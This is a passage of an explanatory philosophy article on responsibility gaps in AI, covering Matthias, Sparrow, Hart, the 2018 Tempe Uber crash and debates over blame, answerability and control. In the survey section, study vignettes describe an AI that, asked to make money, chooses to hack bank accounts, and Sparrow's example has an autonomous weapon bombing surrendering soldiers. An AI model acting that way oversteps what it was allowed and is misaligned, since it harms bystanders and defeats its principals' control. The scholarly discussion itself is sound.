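# Culpability, answerability, public accountability and active responsibility: four kinds of responsibility gap in AI

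## What can "responsibility gap" mean?

A responsibility gap, in the ethics and law of artificial intelligence (AI), is a case in which some form of responsibility seems due but nobody bears it. The phrase dates from 2004, when it described machines that learn. It has since been applied to autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and software that public offices use to make decisions about citizens. Some writers mean that nobody deserves blame for a harm. Others mean that nobody can explain it, that no public body can demand an explanation, or that nobody took care beforehand. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats these as four connected problems and names each one.

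### A housing payment stops

Suppose a city office pays part of a family's rent, and one month the payment stops. The office runs such decisions through a chain of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools and acting on other systems. One agent reads the family's records, another scores the file, and a third writes and sends the letter that ends the payment. A vendor built the agents on top of another company's model. The first agent picked up an outdated entry showing a second income in the household, the score fell below the cut-off, and no employee looked at the file before the letter went out. The family qualified all along and is now behind on the rent.

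Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong. A person is culpable only if they are a moral agent, had control over what happened, knew enough about it, and have no good excuse. The official who signed the contract may have asked for accuracy tests and received good results. The vendor's engineers never saw the register with the stale entry, and the company behind the model may not know that the housing office exists. One of them may still have been careless, but we can't tell from these facts alone.

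The family will probably ask first who can tell them why. This is a question about answerability. A person is answerable when others can rightly ask for her reasons for what she did, whether or not blame follows. The clerk at the counter can read out the score. The vendor may be able to trace the score's origin from its logs, but the family has no dealings with the vendor.

Public accountability is an actor's obligation to explain its conduct to a forum, meaning a body that can question, judge and impose consequences, such as the city council, a court or an audit office. In the case of the letter, the council can presumably summon the head of the housing office. It is less clear whether it can summon the vendor, or whether the head of the office would have anything useful to tell it.

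Active responsibility means seeing, accepting and being able to carry out a duty to prevent harm and promote shared values. Here, somebody could have asked how old the register was before the first letter went out. The office and the vendor may each have assumed that the other had checked the data.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If the vendor finds the stale entry within an hour and tells the family, the family has its reason, but nobody is any more blameworthy than before. If an engineer turns out to have known about the stale entries and kept quiet, someone is to blame, but the family may still be waiting for a reason.

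### Where the phrase comes from

Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase to the debate in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper is about "learning automata", machines that can change their own rules of behaviour while they operate. In one example, a vehicle on Mars steers using stored pictures of the terrain it has crossed and estimates of how hard each crossing was. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias held that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to be justly held responsible. He called these cases the responsibility gap.

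As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read Matthias, this covers only the question of blame in the housing case and leaves out the other three. Matthias's examples mostly support that reading, since in each he looks for someone who could justly take responsibility for damage. But his opening definition is wider. He counts a person as responsible either when she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs on request, or when others may rightly resent, censure, thank or praise her. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper. Explanation was therefore part of the concept from the start, but his argument depends on control, makes little use of explanation and hardly mentions public forums.

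### Why one word covers so much

The ambiguity is much older than AI. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" and illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reprints and explains in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014) reports that Hart wrote eight essays on responsibility and that only the eighth attempted a full-scale treatment of the word's different senses.

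As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. The captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible, and this is the same sense of the word, since a cause need not be a person. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. This is capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand and control what one does. The courts found him criminally responsible for his negligence and civilly responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart called this liability-responsibility, which in law means a duty to pay or to undergo punishment.

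In the housing case, the office has the role, the reading agent's mistake is a cause, and liability depends on the local law. On the capacity to bear blame, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts Hart's list to AI, allows that an AI system can cause things and have tasks. But it assigns the system no moral or legal duties, on the ground that the system cannot choose not to act as it does. The sentence "the AI was responsible for the mistake" is true if it means that the agent's misreading was among the causes, and false, on this view, if it means that the agent deserves blame or has to pay. Talk of a gap tends to start here, because the most visible cause of the harm cannot bear the other kinds of responsibility people are looking for.

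Johnson builds culpability, which Hart does not list under its own name, from the senses he does list. On her account, a person is typically blameworthy when she had the capacity to understand and control her behaviour, did something she was not supposed to do (neglecting a role, for instance), and thereby caused the harm. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, so that a burglar gets in. The guard meets all three conditions, but no one in the housing office clearly does. The agents contributed to the wrong decision but lacked the capacity. The officials and engineers have the capacity and also contributed, but it is disputed whether any of them did something they were not supposed to do.

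Blame is only part of what people want from one another. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, took up the philosopher J. R. Lucas's complaint that traditional accounts, including Hart's, concentrate on it too much. Gardner focused instead on what he called basic responsibility, which is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse. The explanation need not be good, so someone who knocks a stranger over and offers a feeble excuse is still answering for herself. Someone whom the wind blew sideways can also explain what happened, but her explanation contains no reasons of her own, and for Gardner she has explained herself away. A clerk who can tell the family only that the score came out low is in nearly the same position. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw their notion of answerability largely from Gardner's work.

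Responsibility can also be divided by time. In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), a study of complex organisations, Mark Bovens distinguished passive responsibility, which looks back at what has already happened, from active responsibility, which looks ahead. The chapter titles, as listed by the bookseller Powell's, place accountability under passive responsibility, whether of the organisation as a whole, its leaders, everyone in it or each individual. They place virtue, resignation and refusal, whistleblowing and leaking under active responsibility.

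Ordinary speech blurs the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "What is a person responsible for?" can be a question about who was at fault or about a person's duties. If someone asks the housing office "Who is responsible for the register?" the day after the letter, it will sound like an accusation, but a year earlier it would have been a useful question about the division of labour.

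### The four definitions

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci drew on this material to make a revised list of four forms of responsibility. Culpability, answerability and public accountability are passive in Bovens's sense, and only active responsibility is forward-looking.

| Form of responsibility | Direction in time | Who owes what to whom | What is missing when there is a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Backward | A person who did wrong, with intention, knowledge or control and without an excuse, deserves blame from the victim and from society | A person whom others can fairly blame, because AI made the outcome harder to predict and control and so supplied new, legitimate excuses |
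| Answerability (their "moral accountability") | Backward | People owe one another, in some circumstances, an explanation of their reasons and actions | Someone who can explain: a doctor, for example, cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system produced |
| Public accountability | Backward | Public agents owe a public forum an explanation of their actions | Conduct that the forum can examine, because discretion has moved to IT experts and data analysts, often in private companies |
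| Active responsibility | Forward | Those who design, manage or use AI owe it to the people it affects to prevent harm and to promote goals and values that society shares | Awareness of the duty, or the ability or motivation to fulfil it |

Culpability doesn't fit well in a table of debts, because a wrongdoer does not owe anyone blame in the way an official owes the council a report. Others direct blame at her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also notice that people have reason to avoid being culpable but to want to be answerable, because answerability is part of reflecting on one's own actions and having meaningful relations with others. Engineers might therefore welcome a remedy that frees everyone from blame, but lose something if it also frees them from having to explain their actions.

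The list also has no row for liability. *Varieties of responsibility* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2018), whose authors' work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use, lists five kinds: blameworthiness, accountability, liability, obligation and virtue. There is a case for keeping liability separate, because it can exist without culpability. In Johnson's illustration of strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Similarly, a court might order the vendor to pay the family's arrears without finding that anybody there deserved blame.

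### What "accountability" refers to

The terms in the table are not standard, and "accountability" is the one most likely to mislead. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it for both explanation between persons and explanation to a public forum. Porter and colleagues use it for being liable to moral sanction, which is close to culpability. The philosopher David Shoemaker likewise ties accountability to blame and reserves answerability for owing reasons. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams, summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI as putting "accountable" and "answerable" into a single question about moral responsibility. Johnson's use of "liability" sometimes includes a duty to explain what happened.

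This produces disagreements that are only verbal. For example, someone might claim that a more explainable scoring model would close the accountability gap in the housing case. The claim is at least partly right if accountability means giving the family reasons, but if it means that somebody deserves censure, a clearer score does not by itself make anyone deserve it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still argue about the claim. The disputes stay separate if "answerability" refers to the reasons that those affected can ask for, "culpability" refers to blame, and "public accountability" is used only where there is a forum.

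### A gap and a mere absence

Often nobody is responsible for a misfortune, yet there is no responsibility gap. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) describes a gap as a "mismatch" in which the leading theories allow us to attribute less responsibility to any person or group of persons than robust intuitions suggest someone should bear.

A storm that destroys a house after everybody took all reasonable precautions creates no such mismatch. The owner may want someone to hold responsible, and the wish is understandable, but Da Silva reports that all parties to the debate think it would be unreasonable to expect it. Matthias has a similar case. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, society bears the cost, and Matthias treats this as an ordinary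 accident. (It is fair to wonder whether his learning vehicle is so different. A lost machine on an empty planet does not obviously cry out for a culprit. A patient whom a learning system wrongly diagnoses with lung cancer, another of his examples, makes the intuition much stronger.)

Under a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which Da Silva discusses, a responsibility gap exists when something with merely minimal agency does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. In the housing case, suppose a human clerk had taken the stale entry at face value and stopped the payment without calling the family. It seems natural to hold the clerk at least partly responsible, so if nobody is responsible when the agents do it, there is a gap. If a flood in the archive had delayed the payment instead, the test would find no gap,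 because there would be no act to compare with the clerk's.

A mismatch can also be partial. Da Silva points out that in the standard cases, which many authors describe as ones where "no one" is responsible, some people do bear some of the responsibility. One such case, which he takes from Philip Pettit, is the sinking of a ferry in the English Channel in March 1987, which drowned nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, with poor routines of checking and management. But the courts failed to identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault, and nobody received what might seem an appropriate penalty. The housing case could turn out like this. The official who decided that no employee needed to look at the files may deserve a reproach, but a family facing eviction may seem to warrant more, and the gap is the difference between the two.

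Half of this definition rests on intuition, which makes it easy to contest. A sceptic can deny that the intuition is robust, or argue that the theory is too strict and somebody was responsible after all. Da Silva suggests that the intuitions plausibly have to be justified as well as robust. This helps, but the dispute then becomes about what would justify them.

He also meant the definition for backward-looking moral responsibility. It can cover a missing explanation or apology as well as missing blame, but he thinks that putting public accountability and active responsibility under the same heading risks confusion. The plainer test, whether the missing responsibility was due in the first place, applies more widely. If a curious neighbour asks the office why the family lost its payment and gets no reply, there is no responsibility gap, because the office owed reasons to the family but not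 to the neighbour. The test also works for precautions. Nobody neglects a duty by failing to guard against a danger that nobody could have known about, but a housing office ought to know that its registers go out of date.

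## When is nobody to blame, and do such cases exist?

A culpability gap occurs when blame seems due for a harm but nobody deserves it. Since Matthias's paper, philosophers have argued over whether AI produces such gaps, and some now deny that there can be any. They mostly disagree about what a person must have done, known and controlled before others can fairly blame her.

### What blame requires and what defeats it

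*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) gives three conditions for blame that most philosophers accept, although they disagree about the details. The wrongdoer must be a moral agent, which means she can recognise moral reasons and act on them. She must have had causal control, which means she performed the action or caused its result. She must also have known, or should have known, that the action was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences. An official who never asks how old a housing register is doesn't know that an entry in it is out of date. If asking was part of her job, her ignorance is her own fault and does not protect her from blame.

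The software cannot be to blame, because it does not meet the condition of moral agency. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call something a "minimal agent" if it has goals and beliefs of some kind and can act on its own, but cannot respond to moral considerations. They work on the assumption that autonomous machines are minimal agents and that organisations such as companies are moral agents.

A person can seem to meet all three conditions and still not deserve blame, because she has a justification, an excuse or an exemption. She has a justification if a stronger obligation overrides the one she broke. For example, if she promised to help a friend move house but her mother suddenly needs urgent care, she does nothing wrong by staying with her mother. If she has an excuse, her action is still wrong, but something about the situation, such as dizziness, coercion or ignorance that was not her fault,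 removes the blame. An exemption depends on the kind of agent she is. A young child does not yet have enough moral control to deserve blame, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give psychopathy as another example.

If there are culpability gaps in AI, they arise because the machine is exempt from blame and everyone around it has an excuse. But a person with an excuse can be indirectly responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver who is unable to brake in time is still to blame for the crash, because he was sober when he started drinking and could have left the car at home. Much of the dispute over AI is about how far back it is fair to trace a harm in this way.

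### Matthias's argument

Matthias began with ordinary machines. He argued that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do and so lets her use it predictably. By using the machine as the manual specifies, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something outside its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

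This breaks down with a machine that keeps changing its own rules, because no manual can specify what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. Idle lifts should wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference there, but not the week after. A system that learns this way will sometimes get it wrong, so its errors are part of how it learns rather than a manufacturing defect. If a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an expensive meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually get close to the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

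As an argument about blame, this has five steps:

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its rules while it operates, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, neither of them has enough control to deserve blame.
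4. The machine does not deserve blame either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Some of these actions do harm for which blame is due.

Matthias focused mainly on the people, and Oimann and Tollon make the step about the machine explicit in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. If all five steps hold, blame is due for some harms but nobody deserves it. Matthias concluded that society has to choose between giving up learning machines and accepting a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He thought giving them up was unrealistic because simpler machines with fixed programs can't handle the tasks people now need machines for.

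The step about learning is narrower than it needs to be. In the housing case, the letter could surprise everyone even if none of the agents learned anything while in use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that systems can be opaque, complex and unpredictable without learning, so a version of the argument applies to many more systems than Matthias had in mind.

The step about control is more doubtful. Matthias granted in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He set this aside as a separate issue, and added that there may have been no safe alternative. His critics think it is the main issue, because a manufacturer that cannot control what a lift does at a given moment can still control whether to sell it.

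### Sparrow's version for weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity that would normally be a war crime. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The weapon had reasons for the bombing, but they could not justify the killing.

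Sparrow considers whether to blame the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, or the weapon itself. The designers built it to make its own choices, and he thinks it is unfair to blame them for a choice they could neither predict nor control. The officer sent it into battle but did not pick the target. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Oimann and Tollon summarise the result as a machine competent enough to exonerate its developers and commanders but not to bear responsibility itself.

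Sparrow then adds a premise that Matthias does not have, that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for unjustified killings. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, whereas Matthias thought that society could not give up the machines.

The officer's excuse is probably the weakest part of this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable if he knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission and it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. For both the commander and the manager, the unpredictability was a reason not to go ahead. It excuses only someone who had no way of knowing about it, or who had good enough reasons to accept the risk.

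### Many hands

The problem of many hands, which is older than machine learning, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that no single contributor seems responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the idea to work on bureaucracies and companies by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and Bovens in 1998. They hold that AI creates new versions of the problem and makes it more visible. For an automated car, the contributors may include a driver, a manufacturer, a second company that supplies the digital systems and a third that supplies the machine learning. Other drivers' trips provide some of the data, and public agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

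It can be hard to find anyone to blame in two kinds of case, and only the second is a culpability gap. In the first, someone did something seriously wrong and deserves blame, but the organisation is too complicated for outsiders to find out who it was. Better records might identify that person. In the second, everyone made a small mistake of the kind people make every week, and the mistakes happened to combine. Better records would not help, because there is no serious wrongdoer to find. The Channel ferry disaster may have been a case of the second kind.

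Some philosophers reply that the organisation itself is to blame. David Copp imagined a case in which every member of a group has an excuse or a justification, yet it is implausible that nobody is to blame for what the group did. He concluded that the group must be a moral agent in its own right. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that if a group cannot respond to moral reasons, it is exempt from blame, and no intuition, however strong, can make it a moral agent. The same objection would apply to an argument that an AI system must be blameworthy because nobody else is. But companies have a much better claim to be moral agents than their software has, so in many AI cases the company may be to blame even if none of its employees did anything very bad.

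### Why it would matter if nobody were to blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to worry. People who can count on having a legitimate excuse have less incentive to be careful. Victims are less likely to receive compensation (although the law can require payment without fault). People also find it harder to make sense of their resentment when they cannot fairly direct it at anyone, and they may come to feel helpless or sceptical about putting wrongs right.

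In 2016 John Danaher named this problem about resentment the "retribution gap". People who suffer a serious harm tend to want someone punished for it, and he expected them to still want this when a robot does the harm and no person deserves the punishment. The gap is the mismatch between this desire and what anyone deserves. It can exist even if the desire is a mistake, so showing that nobody deserved blame does not remove it. One danger is that people will find a scapegoat.

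A stronger version of the worry about incentives is that people will exploit the gap on purpose. Philip Pettit suggested that individuals could hide behind organisations, and a Council of Europe study made a similar complaint about large technology companies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a good reply, which is that someone who arranges for a machine to do her wrongdoing in order to escape blame is to blame for arranging it. This reply works less well for a company that never planned to escape blame but did not look very hard for problems. Blaming that company requires showing that it should have looked harder, which is often the point in dispute.

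### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not assign blame for them, reported in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found several problems with the car. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or some other object, and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second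 because they were concerned about false alarms, and Volvo's collision-avoidance system was off while Uber's software was controlling the car.

The investigators listed further contributing factors. Uber assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and did too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. Some months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. Arizona's transportation department did not oversee the testing sufficiently. Herzberg had taken drugs and was crossing outside a crosswalk.

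In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez bore some blame, because she could have braked and knew that watching the road was her job. She wasn't quite a scapegoat, since a scapegoat is innocent. But she was the only person the criminal courts punished, although other people had decided how the software treated pedestrians, how long it waited before braking and whether a second person sat in the car. Whether any of them deserved blame depends on what they knew and what they should have checked. The difficulty here is not the one Matthias described, because the car had not taught itself to ignore people away from crosswalks. Tempe is better evidence for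 the problem of many hands, and for the worry that blame falls on whoever was closest to the accident.

### Accidents and indirect blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there are no culpability gaps, which they call "responsibility gaps". On their definition, a gap exists if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though no human being can be blamed for it. (Veluwenkamp revised this definition in 2025.) They think the idea is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it, and the two parts of the definition can never both be true.

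The argument looks valid, but I don't think it applies much beyond the definition it starts from. On Da Silva's definition, a gap depends partly on an intuition that someone should bear more responsibility, and people can have that intuition even when nobody is a suitable target. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that other conceptions of responsibility gaps, on which responsibility need not be deficient, are also useful.

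Their other argument does not depend on the definition, and it is the strongest case the sceptics have. They think that people see culpability gaps because they overlook one of two possibilities. The first is that what happened was an accident and nobody is to blame. A sober, careful driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes has an excuse, and nobody else is to blame either. The second is that someone is indirectly to blame. To identify who that might be, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an organisation or machine does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers, managers and regulators, who make its actions possible. If a machine injures a factory worker because the safety officers never put the required safeguards in place, the safety officers are to blame. The operators have an excuse, since checking the safeguards was not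 their job. A self-driving car has no operator, but its engineers may have been negligent.

This means, contrary to Matthias, that control over a machine's design or over the decision to use it can be enough for blame, even without control over the particular action. Matthias seems to have moved partly towards this view. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap requires taking on the big technology companies and rich people whose money lets them ignore the rules.

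Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to comparing machines with adult humans. Sparrow noted that a human who had done what the weapon did would immediately face a war crimes charge, and Himmelreich built a similar comparison into his test for a gap. But a minimal agent is more like a young child, and nobody sees a gap when a young child does harm and isn't blamed for it. In the housing case, the comparison with a careless clerk suggested a gap. If the office had let a six-year-old decide which payments to stop, nobody would blame the child, and everyone would want to know who had put her in charge.

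A defender of the gap can object on two points. One is the amount of blame. If an engineer was slightly careless and a hundred people died, the blame she deserves seems far too small for what happened. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would answer that the size of a harm does not show how much blame is due. The case of the sober driver supports them, since she deserves no blame however many people she hits.

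The other is a dangerous machine whose makers could not have known it was dangerous. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a blameless accident, however tragic, falls within the range of morally acceptable risk. This seems too hasty, because the makers may have tested the machine as well as anyone could, and the risk may still have been far higher than anybody should have to bear. Nobody is to blame, but it is odd to call the risk acceptable just because nobody knew about it. The sceptics may still be right that no blame is due here. But this is the case Matthias cared about, and the only thing left to argue over is the intuition that somebody should be to blame.

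### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think these cases are worrying because of a control gap rather than a problem with blame. A control gap exists when an agent has less causal control than the moral control it should have or emulate. Machines can only emulate moral control, since they cannot respond to moral reasons but can behave as if they did. The drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he starts the engine, even if he gets home safely, because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. The acceptable level of risk can differ between kinds of agent and may be lower for machines than for people.

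Enablers have a duty to make sure there are no such gaps, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control. It is a second-order duty because its purpose is to put the agent in a position to meet its other obligations. Enablers can fulfil it by turning the artificial agent into a real moral agent, which may not be possible for machines, or by giving human operators the understanding and means to correct it. They can also reduce how much control the artificial agent needs by adding safety barriers or restricting where it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

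The idea of a control gap fits the Tempe crash well. The car had such a gap on every earlier trip, because its software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks and its only safeguard was one person whose attention might wander. People could have asked who should fix that before anyone died. The idea is less helpful for deciding how much control is enough, because that depends on what counts as a morally acceptable risk.

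### Blameless failures below a tolerance level

In a 2016 reply to Sparrow, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed a way to set that level. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report their view, AI may well create culpability gaps, but bridges and buildings do too. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller hold that society has to reduce the total risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to each person it affects, rather than simply add up the benefits and harms. If engineers have made failures as rare as is technologically feasible, then in their view the remaining failures are nobody's fault, and this is not a moral problem.

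Unlike Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, they can accept Matthias's argument and deny only that its conclusion is so bad. The difference may be partly a matter of wording, since a failure that everyone has good reason to accept is hard to distinguish from an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable, but they reply that Simpson and Müller assume what is in dispute. People know roughly what reasonable care consists of for bridges, but it is unclear whether anyone can establish such a standard for AI, since many parties influence how a system behaves and designers may not even be able to tell whether it discriminates. They also ask who would set the standard. If it is whatever is technologically feasible, engineers will tend to decide, and they may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect while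 an informed outsider disagrees. Courts have faced this problem with doctors, and the trend has been away from relying only on professional opinion to decide what counts as malpractice.

This reply shows that a tolerance level excuses people only if whoever set it had the standing to do so, though it does not show that every failure has a culprit. In Tempe, Uber largely decided for itself how much risk other road users would bear, so it could hardly cite that level to show that nobody in the company was at fault.

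### An abundance of responsibility

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI does harm there is too much responsibility rather than too little, by which he means answerability, not blame. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did everything right. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him, and the parents can rightly ask him to account for his part.

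With AI, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres would have caused this alone. Both people are answerable, and neither is less answerable because the other is too. When engineers, testers, regulators and consultants are also involved, asking everyone to answer for the crash becomes impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary.

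Kiener's argument does not challenge the steps about control. The lorry driver is blameless however many people owe the parents an answer. To the objection that blame is still missing, Kiener replies that once there is a feasible and just way of holding people answerable, it's unclear why anyone would need blame as well. He allows that blame may be warranted where an investigation uncovers fault. So he disputes the claim that blame was due in the first place. The challenge is fair, but it depends on a practice of holding people answerable that does not exist yet, and he admits that the number of answerable people makes it hard to set one up. Until it exists, victims may get no answers and have nobody to blame.

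### Whom people actually blame

Carro and Lagnado tested how people assign cause and blame in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). In five online studies, almost 700 people in the UK and the US read a story in which a user and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

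In the first study, 50 participants judged a case in which a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. On average, they gave the AI a blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the fifth described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan.

| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
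|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| User orders hacking, AI described as two components | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) |
| User asks for money, two-component AI chooses hacking | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) |

People did not treat the AI like a human in the same position. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles and had the AI order a human to hack the accounts, participants still blamed the human more than the AI. Another study added a developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or never run the test. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

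Oimann and Tollon explain why there could be a culpability gap even though people readily find someone, or something, to blame. On one family of theories, whether a person is responsible depends on facts about her, such as what she knew and controlled, and people's reactions are at best evidence of those facts. If most people started blaming young children, they would be wrong. On other theories, which go back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, our practices of holding one another responsible make people responsible. Even on these theories, the reaction has to be fitting, so how most people react does not settle who deserves blame.

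The results give a reason for caution. When the AI chose the hacking, the average blame for the user fell from 49.7 to 28.2 if the story described the AI as two components. The user had asked for the same thing in both versions, and it is hard to see how the number of components could affect what he deserved. The two groups took part in separate studies, though, so some of the difference may have other causes. Participants also gave high blame scores to software that, on the usual conditions, cannot deserve any. Some may have meant only that it had caused the losses. If they meant more, the result looks like Danaher's retribution gap, in which people blame something that nobody can meaningfully punish. The studies also cover only one kind of crime, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they would do as jurors or victims.

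### If the sceptics are right

If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that every harm is either an accident or somebody's fault, there is no culpability gap. But the family in the housing case may still have nobody who can tell them why their payment stopped, and the council may still be unable to question the vendor. The sceptics' own proposals also rely on the other forms of responsibility. A duty of moral control achieves nothing unless designers and managers know they have it and can act on it. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level requires a body with the authority to set it and check that companies comply, and the engineers Kiener considers answerable would still have to explain to the family what happened.

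## Who owes an explanation, and can they give it?

Kiener's lorry driver did nothing wrong, but the parents can ask him to explain his part in their child's death, and he can at least tell them what he saw and did. When an AI system contributes to a harm, there may be nobody who has to explain it to the people affected, nobody who can, or nobody who will, and each of these is an answerability gap. How common these gaps are depends on what counts as an answer and on whether people can owe one for something they could not have foreseen.

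### What it takes to answer

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci start from everyday questions that friends ask without meaning to accuse anyone, such as why someone was late or turned down a job. Asking and answering these questions helps people find out what happened and builds trust, and people who expect to be asked tend to think harder about how their actions affect others.

Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, describes two motives people have for answering for what they did. One, which he associates with Hobbes, is to escape punishment and other unpleasant consequences. The other, which he takes from Aristotle, is that a rational being wants there to have been good reasons for what she did, so she wants to answer even when she gains nothing by it. His example is a series of English murder cases from the early 1990s, in which women had killed men who abused them. Some could have reduced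 murder to manslaughter by pleading diminished responsibility on psychiatric evidence, but their supporters wanted them to plead provocation, although it was harder to argue. A woman who pleads provocation claims that she had adequate reasons for her anger, even if she had none for the killing, whereas a woman who pleads diminished responsibility stops explaining herself in terms of reasons.

Basic responsibility, Gardner's name for the ability to explain oneself, therefore requires that a person was able to act on reasons at the time and is able to use those same reasons when she later accounts for what she did. Making up better reasons afterwards doesn't count, though Gardner grants that people often do it.

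Angela Smith has a stricter idea of which reasons matter. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) argues that a person is answerable for something if it would make sense, in principle, to demand that she justify it. The demand makes sense only if the thing reflects her own judgement about what matters. Nobody can justify her height, so "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for a cause. The test covers more than deliberate actions, because what a person fails to notice usually also reflects what she thinks is important. An official who never wondered how old the housing register was didn't decide against checking it, but the family can still ask why it didn't occur to her to check.

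This works less well for organisations, where something may go unchecked for years without anybody having a reason for it. *Answerability without reasons* proposes that people answer to practical standards rather than for their reasons. The housing office would then presumably have to answer for falling short of what a competent benefits office does, whatever its staff were or weren't thinking.

### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

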